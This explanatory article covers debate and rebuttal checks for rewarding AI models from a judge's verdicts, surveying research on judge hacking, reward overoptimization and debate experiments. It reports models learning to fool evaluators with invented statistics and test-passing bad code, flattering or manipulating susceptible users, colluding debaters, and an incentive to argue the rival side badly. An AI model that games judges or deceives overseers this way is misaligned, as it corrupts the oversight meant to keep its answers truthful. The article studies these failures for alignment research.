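# Opposing-argument and rebuttal checks in AI training, and how optimization can game them

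## How the checks work and why anyone would train on them

Opposing-argument and rebuttal checks are two ways of computing the reward when developers train an AI model on a judge's verdicts. The judge is a person or a second model that reads an answer and decides whether to accept it. Normally the judge sees only the answer and any argument the trained model offers for it. With a check, the judge also reads either a case for a rival answer or an objection, and the reward depends only on the verdict given afterward. The checks are meant to stop a model from earning reward for being convincing when it is wrong. The idea goes back to a 2018 proposal from OpenAI, and most attempts to train models on it date from 2024 or later.

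### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), trainers give a model prompts, rate its responses, and adjust it so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward. A short program can rate answers to problems with a known solution, but most work has no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention writing quality and open-ended research. They also note that one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too long for a person to grade quickly. Without an answer key, the rating comes from a judge, which may be a paid rater, a reward model (a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer), or a language model instructed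 to grade.

J(a | argument for a) is how far the judge accepts answer a after reading the argument for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single yes-or-no verdict gives 1 or 0. In the paper behind the DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask the same judge model eight times and average the votes, so six favourable votes give 0.75.

The adjustment step uses only that number. An answer that the judge accepts because it is right gets the same score as an answer whose mistake the judge overlooked, so training makes both more common. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives a small example in which a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a worked solution from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although its last line added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Judge hacking means learning to produce outputs that the judge accepts without making them more correct.

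A model may not need outright trickery to mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judge models graded candidate answers with and without an explanation. When a plausible explanation was added to answers that a judge had labelled "definitely incorrect", the judge accepted 36 to 39% of them. With an empty explanation in the same format, it accepted 10%. Explanations written to persuade did no better than plain ones, so a model that merely learns to justify everything it produces would get much of the undeserved reward.

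### The evidence from human judges, and the dispute over it

People usually cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as the motive for such checks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a stand-in for human ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct (the ground truth), whether a human evaluator approves it, and the cheaper automatic score used in training. They worried that a model trained to raise the automatic score would pick up habits that also fool people.

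The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program. The training reward for APPS was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that human evaluators mostly write a couple of simple tests. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on public chatbot ratings and one trained to imitate human grades on this task. Then 35 evaluators judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that these evaluators accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

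| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed correctness. Wen and colleagues found that the trained QuALITY models invented statistics that evaluators took as authoritative, and the trained programming models wrote tangled, incorrect code that passed the evaluators' own tests. When they trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models fooled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

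In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the earlier paper's code and came to doubt its evidence. The reward models for QuALITY never saw the passage, so they could not reward a correct reading of it. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, which in 86 to 88% of cases was too little to settle the question. A model in that position can learn to sound right but cannot learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and revised the prompts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the hacking disappeared.

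Their rerun covered only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators. When they cut the passages short again but kept the new base model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. So the missing text cannot be the whole explanation, and nobody has separated the effects of the other changes. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, to simulate evaluators without time to read everything, but their paper does not mention that choice.

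The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models is still valid, but it no longer follows that ordinary RLHF, with a properly informed reward model, produces the effect on its own. The experiment is better read as an example of what happens when the judge cannot check the answer, as will often be the case when the judge is weaker than the model it grades.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the incentive, and they point to user feedback as where it has appeared in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and validate their doubts. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*,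 Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models in simulations reliably learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest.

The evidence on AI judges is newer, and the results vary with the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) traces the failure to judges that score plausibility when they have no answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe hacking of judges that give a verdict immediately, while models trained against judges that reason first kept improving, as rated by a stronger judge. That stronger judge is also a model, so its ratings are weaker evidence than a comparison with ground truth.

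### The two checks

Call the model that proposes and defends an answer the answerer, and the model that responds to it the critic. Let a be the answer and b a rival to it. The three rewards differ only in what the judge has read:

- One-sided reward: J(a | argument for a)
- Both-sides reward: J(a | argument for a, argument for b)
- Rebuttal reward: J(a | argument for a, objection to a)

The one-sided arrangement is called consultancy because the judge hears one adviser and no opponent. A both-sides check needs a definite rival answer, so it suits yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A rebuttal check needs only an argument against the answer, so it also works for proofs, programs and essays, which have no clear opposite. The critic can be a fixed model with a prompt, or it can be trained too, usually with a reward of 1 − J, the reverse of the answerer's.

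Both checks are meant to test whether the false answer would have done as well if someone had argued for it as hard. A high score when only one side is argued doesn't answer this. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures something closely related, the difference between what an agent earns for arguing the true answer and what it earns for arguing the false one.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models as legal decision-makers, offers a reason to expect the second argument to matter. It hypothesizes that a judge can be moved by an argument it cannot evaluate, provided that all the arguments point one way. When arguments compete, the judge has to tell which is stronger, and a judge that cannot do so should find them about equally convincing. The reward based on its verdict would then stay near 0.5 whichever answer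 is true. The answerer would learn nothing from that reward, but a false answer would at least not receive 0.8.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents on such contests. Two agents state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of dispute that the players consider decisive, rather than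 survey every destination.

Irving and colleagues also put this in the language of complexity theory. Let H be the judge, q the question, x the answerer's move and y the critic's. Rewarding an answerer alone looks for

∃x. H(q, x)

that is, some x that the judge accepts. Adding one reply changes the condition to

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

some x that the judge accepts whatever the critic says. This is the rebuttal check in ideal form. A real critic supplies one y and not all of them, so the reward is only as good as that single objection.

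In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree with each other, whereas a both-sides check has to assign somebody to the false answer. The proposal also needs only the answerer's opening answer once training is over. Irving and colleagues did assign a liar in their one experiment, which used a judge that could identify a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When two players each named a digit in advance and then chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest player in 88.9% of cases. The players worked by search and did not use language, so the result lends some support to the game's logic but is little evidence about arguments in prose.

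### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the question is which of two sisters in a long story wrote a letter. The correct answer is the elder, but the judge has not read the story. The figures below are invented. The last column shows how much the answerer's average reward rises when it answers ten more questions in every hundred correctly.

| What the judge reads | True answer earns | False answer earns | Gap | Worth of ten more right answers per hundred |
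|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answerer's argument alone | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Also an equally strong opponent | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Also an opponent that is weak whenever the answer is false | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

A judge's verdict can reward persuasion. For example, an answerer that is right 60% of the time has an average score of 0.83 with no opponent. Getting ten more questions right in every hundred would raise this to 0.835. Learning to defend its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones would raise it to 0.85, which is four times the gain and probably takes less work.

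An equal opponent lowers the true answer's score somewhat but lowers the false answer's score much more, so each extra correct answer adds eight times as much reward as before. In the last row, the opponent argues hard against true answers and weakly against false ones, and the gap between their scores nearly disappears. This can happen without bad faith. The answerer and opponent are often copies of one model, and if that model wrongly concludes that the younger sister wrote the letter, its copy may be unable to argue well for the elder. The average reward would be 0.69, compared with 0.54 with the equal opponent, so a developer who watched only the reward would mistake the broken check for an improvement.

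### Cost

A both-sides check roughly doubles how much text must be written and how much the judge must read. Trainers usually sample many answers to each prompt, and a rebuttal check needs a new objection for every sample because each objection has to respond to a specific answer. A both-sides check can sometimes reuse one argument for the rival answer across the whole batch.

However, an equal opponent makes the training signal less noisy. With yes-or-no verdicts and the invented numbers above, telling a true answer from a false one takes about forty times as many verdicts without an opponent as with an equal one, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. The weak opponent adds the same kind of extra text but produces a smaller gap than having no opponent. If the judges are people, their time is the main expense. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to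 predict the human verdicts, which is affordable but adds another approximation between the reward and the truth.

### Matched effort

Matched effort means that both sides have equal ability, resources and motivation to argue well. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on players of roughly equal strength, since an answerer that is too strong could tell lies its opponent cannot refute. A critic that is too strong also does harm, because it gets true answers rejected. Using the same network for both players equalizes their raw ability, but the order of speaking may still favour whoever goes first or last. To correct for this, Irving and colleagues propose simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or a points handicap as in the board game Go.

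It is harder to make both AIs equally motivated. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Opposed rewards give each side a reason to try to win, but do not guarantee that it knows how to do so.

### Goodharting

Goodharting is the loss of a measure's link to what it was meant to measure once somebody optimizes it. The standard measurement of it for language models is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of human labels they let one large reward model play the part of the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized against the imitations. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the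 one with the highest score. Under both methods the true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N they fitted

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true reward, d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the outputs have shifted from the starting model (the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the imitation. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They settled on the formula using N up to 1,000, and it then held for N up to 60,000.

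Noise in the score cannot easily explain the fall. If the imitation equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimization wastes some effort on the noise but still raises the true reward. A decline suggests that the optimizer has reached outputs on which the imitation is systematically wrong. More training data does not help much either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. By that formula, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. This is a reason to change what the judge reads instead of only collecting more data for it.

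But a verdict after two arguments is still a proxy, and training can still optimize the answerer to exploit it. If the critic is also being trained, it too can be rewarded for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worry that "training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous," and admit that the obvious fix, rewarding both agents when both are honest, would let them agree on a consistent lie.

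Rejecting correct answers can also harm the model being trained. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a model with a judge that had rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On new questions, the model refused to name 98% of such capitals, although it could still name 94% of them correctly when "I don't know" was blocked. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem. If a critic repeatedly persuades the judge to reject one kind of correct answer, the model could plausibly learn to withhold those answers too.

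## Measuring how much better the truth does than its opposite

The invented example above turned on the gap between what a true answer and a false answer earn. Researchers can measure this gap for real judges. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery built the benchmark mentioned earlier around it and presented the work at a 2025 workshop as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They call their measure the agent score difference, where the agent is the model that argues. On each question the agent argues once for the true answer and once for the false one, and each time the judge reports how probable it finds the answer that the agent defended. The measure is

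log p(true answer, when argued for) − log p(false answer, when argued for)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that one, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. When the difference is positive, an agent scores higher by arguing for the truth. When it is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer the truth, and when it is negative, the agent scores higher by arguing for the false answer.

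The two probabilities in this example add up to 1.4 because the formula takes them from different scenarios. In the first, the judge hears only the case for the true answer and assigns that answer 0.8 and the false one 0.2. In the second, the judge hears only the case for the false answer and assigns that answer 0.6 and the true one 0.4. The formula uses the 0.8 and the 0.6. In a debate, the judge hears both cases in either scenario, so the two probabilities should add up to about 1, as 0.7 and 0.3 do.

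Because of the logarithm, the difference depends only on the ratio of the two scores. A judge that gives nearly every answer a low score, and gave these two 0.08 and 0.06, would also produce a difference of 0.29.

### Why judge accuracy can mislead

Most debate experiments report how often the judge reaches the right answer. Sudhir and colleagues object to this measure with an example they call OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge believes it. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the judge is 90% accurate, which would beat many serious protocols. But the judge would have believed the opposite answer just as readily, so the agent score difference is zero. The accuracy comes entirely from the agent's current good behaviour, which a reward based on such a judge would do nothing to preserve.

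Something close to OpenTrust has occurred in practice. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied "open" consultancy, in which the consultant defends whichever answer it chooses. It chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions with no hidden article, and 71% of questions with images. Judges were about as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. On the hidden-article questions, they were still more accurate than judges of a comparable debate, because agreeing with a consultant that is right 88% of the time usually gives the right answer. The debate judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, which is what matters if the verdict is used as a reward.

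Accuracy is less misleading when the experimenter assigns the sides. Suppose a consultant defends the true and the false answer equally often, and the judge accepts a share T of the true answers and a share F of the false ones. Then

accuracy = ½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F)

so accuracy above 50% is simply half the gap between T and F. With 0.8 and 0.6 it would be 60%. This makes it possible to read some later results in the benchmark's terms. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing. People who heard a single consultant were right 48.75% of the time. If the consultants defended each side equally often, people accepted false claims slightly more readily than true ones, by 2.5 percentage points. After a debate, people were right 57.6%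 of the time, which puts the true claim about 15 points ahead of the false one. The debate group had also started from worse prior beliefs (41.3% correct, against 51.25%), so its final score probably understates what the debates did.

Carro and colleagues report accuracy and cite the benchmark only as an example of giving debaters tools that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoid plain accuracy for much the same reason as Sudhir and colleagues, which is that accuracy favours judges that always return the same verdict. They use macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. Macro-F1 doesn't require anyone to argue for an answer they think is false, but it can't show how the judge would respond if someone did.

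### The benchmark experiment

Sudhir and colleagues used 100 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge was always gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. To get a convincing false answer to each problem, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet brainstorm mistakes, draft wrong solutions and pick the most plausible. They steered it toward conceptual errors, such as subtracting the wrong way round, because an agent with a calculator would not plausibly get the arithmetic wrong.

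They compared four protocols. In NaiveJudge, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. In Propaganda, the judge also reads one side's argument, and in Consultancy, it can also question that side. In Debate, two sides argue, either in turn or simultaneously.

For the results, they replaced the logarithm with a Brier score, which penalizes a probability by the square of its distance from the outcome. The published values imply that they summed this penalty over both answers, which would let the agent score difference range from −2 to 2. They also estimated how well the judge would do if agents tended to argue for whichever side earned them a higher score, and a perfect result on this second measure is zero.

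| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.142 to −0.158 |
| NaiveJudge | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.545 to −0.629 |

Debate ranked first on both measures, though it had little room to improve on what the judge already knew. On the scale just described, NaiveJudge's score of 1.235 means that gpt-4o-mini gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.81 without hearing any argument. Debate raised this to about 0.85. The number of turns made no clear difference. Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative, and the gap between NaiveJudge and Propaganda is too small to be meaningful on 100 questions.

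Consultancy did surprisingly badly. Conversation seems to have made this judge much easier to mislead, although one would expect a judge that can ask questions to be harder to fool than one that can only listen to a speech. Longer exposure to the consultant can't explain this, because the difference was still only 0.367 in the shortest version, where the judge's side asked one question and the consultant answered once.

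The prompts may explain part of the drop. The Propaganda agents received the same instructions as the debaters, which mentioned an opponent and asked for a plausible reading of the question that would make the assigned answer right. The consultants were told that neither the answer nor the arguments had to be correct and that convincing the judge was the only goal, so they were freer to invent things, regardless of the conversation. The model asking the questions was also told that it was talking to "an informed consultant", although the prompt warned that the consultant might be untruthful. Giving both kinds of agent the same instructions could separate the effects of the prompts from those of the conversation. In preliminary tests with a different model, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, which is another reason not to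 generalize from the benchmark result.

Sudhir and colleagues also looked at whether truth's advantage grows as agents get better at persuading the judge. It did in all four versions of Debate, with slopes between 0.67 and 1.96, which they count in debate's favour. In Consultancy the slopes ranged from −7.2 to 6.8. Propaganda had the steepest slope, at 12.1, but that doesn't show that one-sided speeches are the safest way to supervise a strong model. With only five agents, the slopes are too noisy to support much.

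An average can also hide questions on which lying scores better than telling the truth. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should also examine the worst differences, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could do serious damage.

### The false side has to be argued well

Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on models simulating the false side well. They instruct each debater to argue as well as it can, "as otherwise the entire experiment will be invalidated." If it doesn't, the false answer scores too low and the protocol looks better than it is. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, suppose the model could have raised the false answer to 0.75 by arguing harder. The real difference would then be 0.06 instead of 0.29, and the benchmark would have overstated the incentive to be truthful more than fourfold.

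Three papers give reasons to expect this error. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained the models used as debaters to be honest, which may hamper the debater that has to lie. *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes the same point about models rewarded for truthful answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue better for what they already believe.

Elasky and colleagues raise a different objection to assigned sides, arguing that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. This objection is fair if the aim is to predict how often today's models will mislead a judge, since they may seldom choose to. It is weaker against the agent score difference, which is meant to show whether a model would score higher by lying than by telling the truth. Training could push a model toward lying even if it starts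 out honest.

### Turning the difference into a reward

Calculating this difference requires knowing which answer is true, so developers can't use it to train a model on questions where they need a judge.

There is a version that needs no labels. Let a be the answer that the model chooses and b its rival. Have the model argue for each, show the judge the two arguments separately, and subtract:

margin = log p(a, when argued for) − log p(b, when argued for)

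The margin equals the agent score difference when a is true and the negative of that difference when a is false. With the probabilities above, choosing the true answer earns +0.29 and choosing the false one earns −0.29. A model that always argued both sides at full strength could raise its reward only by improving its arguments or by choosing the answer that is easier to defend. Choosing the more defensible answer leads to the truth wherever the true answer is easier to defend.

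Subtracting the opposite answer's score adds less than it seems to. A one-sided reward of log p(a) would be −0.22 for the true answer and −0.51 for the false one, so it already ranks the true answer higher. The margin doubles the gap between them but requires two verdicts instead of one. It also corrects for questions on which the judge is unusually easy to convince, since that raises both terms, but trainers who compare several answers to the same question get that correction anyway.

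Against this modest benefit, the margin gives the model a new way to earn reward. Multiplying the chosen answer's probability by 1.2, from 0.80 to 0.96, raises the margin from 0.29 to 0.47. Dividing the rival's probability by 1.2, from 0.60 to 0.50, raises it by exactly the same amount. And a probability cannot go above 1, so improving the chosen case soon stops paying, while the reward for ruining the rival's case has no upper limit. These invented numbers show what that does to a wrong answer:

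| What the model does | Chosen answer | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the true answer, argues both sides fully | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.29 |
| Chooses the false answer, argues both sides fully | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Chooses the false answer, makes a perfect case for it | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.22 |
| Chooses the false answer, argues badly for the true one | 0.60 | 0.10 | +1.79 |

Even a flawless defence of the false answer earns less reward than honest work on the true one. But a bad argument for the truth earns six times as much as honest work, and it is easy to write because it only has to concede the point or include a mistake that the judge will notice. The model can learn to do this without planning to cheat, because its arguments for the rival answer will vary in quality between samples, and training reinforces the samples in which they happened to be weak.

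Dropping the logarithms limits the damage because the margin then cannot exceed 1, but taking a point from the rival still raises the margin as much as adding a point to the chosen answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tried several such scales for a debate reward and chose the judge's plain probability.

Letting the judge read both arguments together doesn't help either. In a simple model, the judge's log-odds for a equal the strength of the argument for a minus the strength of the argument for b. Weakening the argument for b then raises the log-odds as much as strengthening the argument for a by the same amount. This holds both for double consultancy, in which the judge sees two arguments written independently, and for a full debate. The incentive to weaken one argument comes from rewarding a single writer for the result of both.

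The remedy is to reward the rival argument for its own success, as zero-sum debate does, so that a weak argument lowers its writer's reward. The same network can write for both sides as long as the trainer applies each reward only to the text that earned it. A frozen copy of the model could also write the rival arguments, since it isn't being trained and so can't learn to argue badly. But the trained model will keep getting better at arguing while the copy does not, so the margin will grow on wrong answers as well as right ones.

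## Hearing both sides: New York University's debate training of 2024

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University were the first to show that training a model to win zero-sum debates can make a judge's verdicts more accurate. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also tests the judge in three setups without rebuttals. The comparison helps to show whether a judge benefits from hearing a second case, weighing the two cases together, or reading each side's reply to the other.

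### A judge that sees only quotations

The task came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which members of the university's debate team argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge got a question with two possible answers, and the debaters could reveal short passages, verified as genuine by the software. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a randomly assigned answer. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were equally accurate in both formats.

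Arnesen and colleagues also hid the story from the judge, and used models as both debaters and judge. They took questions from the hard part of QuALITY. Readers usually got these questions wrong when they had 45 seconds to skim the story, but right when they had unlimited time. The false answer was the one readers had marked as most tempting. The debaters were two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model adapted to read long texts. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. A program marked which quotations appeared in the story. The judge read all four speeches with these marks and stated how confident it was in its choice.

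The choice of judge mattered because a credulous judge had caused some of consultancy's poor results in an earlier experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had staged similar debates between stronger models without training them, using best-of-N to select persuasive speeches. Model judges were right 76% of the time after debate and 54% after consultancy, while human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time. Selecting for more persuasive debaters raised the model judge's accuracy, but selecting for more persuasive consultants lowered it. The model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Since half of the consultants were defending a false answer, the judge must have accepted more than 80% of the false answers, even if it accepted every true one, and so been right less than 60% of the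 time.

GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, initially sided with the consultant 72% of the time. To make it less credulous, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,600 human verdicts from the two earlier experiments. They also told it that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer, and that it should be suspicious if a consultant's evidence was weaker than someone defending the right answer could offer.

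### How the reward works

The reward for a speech is the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debate. Arnesen and colleagues estimated it by branching. On each question they picked one debater as the target and had it write two openings, while the opponent wrote one. Each opening then led to its own second round, in which the target again wrote two speeches and the opponent one. This produced four complete debates for the judge to decide. With invented verdicts, they might look like this:

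| Target's opening | Target's second speech | Judge's final confidence in the target's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Version A | 0.70 |
| First | Version B | 0.60 |
| Second | Version C | 0.50 |
| Second | Version D | 0.30 |

An opening's score is the average verdict of the two debates that followed from it, so the first gets 0.65 and the second 0.40. A second speech's score is the verdict of the only debate it appears in. The nine speeches and four verdicts give three comparisons, between the two openings, between A and B, and between C and D.

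The trainers fed these comparisons into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the better of two texts more likely and the worse one less likely. Standard DPO uses only the fact that one text won. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the size of the win, so they trained the model toward a preference of

P(speech 1 preferred to speech 2) = σ(γ(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the two rewards, γ is a constant that they set to 7 for debate, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The openings above differ by 0.25, which gives a preference of 0.85. Versions A and B differ by only 0.10, which gives 0.67, so the model learns less from the choice between them.

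Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, rewarded debaters on the same kind of task using the judge's log-odds, which keep growing as the judge approaches certainty. When Arnesen and colleagues tried log-odds, their model won only 42% of its debates against one trained on the plain probability.

Both speeches in a comparison defend the same answer to the same question, so if that answer is easy to defend, both score well and neither gains an advantage. The trainers did not need to know which answer was true. They used 1,252 questions, made each side the target once, and collected 7,512 comparisons in each of two rounds of training.

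Easy positions are a bigger problem when two versions of the model debate each other, because the version assigned the true answer will often win for that reason alone. Arnesen and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues before them, had each pair debate every question twice, swapping sides in between. Suppose the newer version scores 0.80 when it defends the true answer and 0.35 when it defends the false one. The older version then scores 0.65 and 0.20, respectively. Each version loses when it defends the false answer, but the newer one wins the match with an average of 0.575 to 0.425. By this measure, the model's win rate against other versions rose from 31% before debate training to 67% after it.

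### Four ways to present the arguments

In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches from one consultant, who defends the true answer half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Debate also lets each side read the opponent's first speech before writing its second.

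The table gives judge accuracy on 433 test questions, averaged over all stages of training. The last two columns split the questions by which answer the model chose to defend when given a free choice before debate training. It chose the true answer 66% of the time.

| Setup | All questions | Model chose the true answer | Model chose the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
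| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Averaging the two consultancies corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too suspicious. Let p be the judge's confidence in the true answer when a consultant defends it, and q its confidence in the false answer when a consultant defends that one. In the second case the judge gives the true answer 1 − q, so the averaged verdict is right when

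½(p + 1 − q) > ½, that is, when p > q

In the earlier example of 0.8 and 0.6, a judge that hears one consultant is right only if that consultant happens to be defending the truth. The average gives the true answer 0.6, so it is right every time. A one-sided reward also favours the truth exactly when p > q, so an accuracy of 72% means that on about 28% of the questions, a consultant would have received at least as much reward for defending the false answer.

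Reading the cases side by side adds another three points. A judge can then notice, for instance, that one side has a passage that settles the question while the other relies on general description.

Debate adds two more points overall, almost all from questions where the model had preferred the false answer. Those questions matter most for training, since a model answering them directly would get them wrong. But refutation is probably not the cause of the gain. Debate differed from double consultancy in two ways. The speakers could reply to each other, and the researchers had trained them against an opponent, whereas the consultants had trained only to win single consultancies.

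Arnesen and colleagues separated these two differences by training another set of models on debates with one speech per side. Neither side can reply in such a debate, so the judge reads what it would read in a one-turn double consultancy. The judge was just as accurate as after two turns. Before training, the debaters and consultants did equally well in this format. From halfway through training onward, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant. So what the debaters learned by training against an opponent helped the judge even when they could not rebut anything.

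One printed debate, about why a family is travelling together, shows how weak the refutations could be. One debater argues that they are missionaries and quotes a character's hopes of building up a community. The other argues that they want to make money and quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation, in nearly identical words. A model with 8 billion parameters may be bad at rebuttal, or the judge may ignore good rebuttals, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two. The small model is probably not the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in their 2024 study, also found that three rounds were no better than one, with much stronger debaters.

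This result fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relied on lies being easy to refute. It is more encouraging for a both-sides check, because an opposing argument written independently gave nearly all the benefit, and trainers can generate it in parallel with the first argument.

### What the models learned

Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the course of debate training, a statistically significant gain (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge stayed fixed, and the debaters' reward did not depend on whether it was right. Accuracy rose both on questions where the model had preferred the truth and on those where it had not. In Radhakrishnan's earlier work, reinforcement learning made Claude 2 debaters more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. His judge did improve, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but he was also training it on the correct answers.

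Consultancy training made the consultant more convincing too. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at first and about 50% by the end, but became no more accurate. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the judge went from accepting 54% of true answers to 68%, and from 18% of false answers to 32%. The consultant would then have improved equally at defending true and false answers, as one would expect from a one-sided reward.

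Training also changed the debater's and consultant's speeches in different ways. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version that had only imitated earlier transcripts. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this result was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first, even though it had been told to add new material. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one. A trick such as repetition may also work equally well for both answers. In a debate, both sides can use it and its effect cancels out, but a lone consultant keeps the whole benefit.

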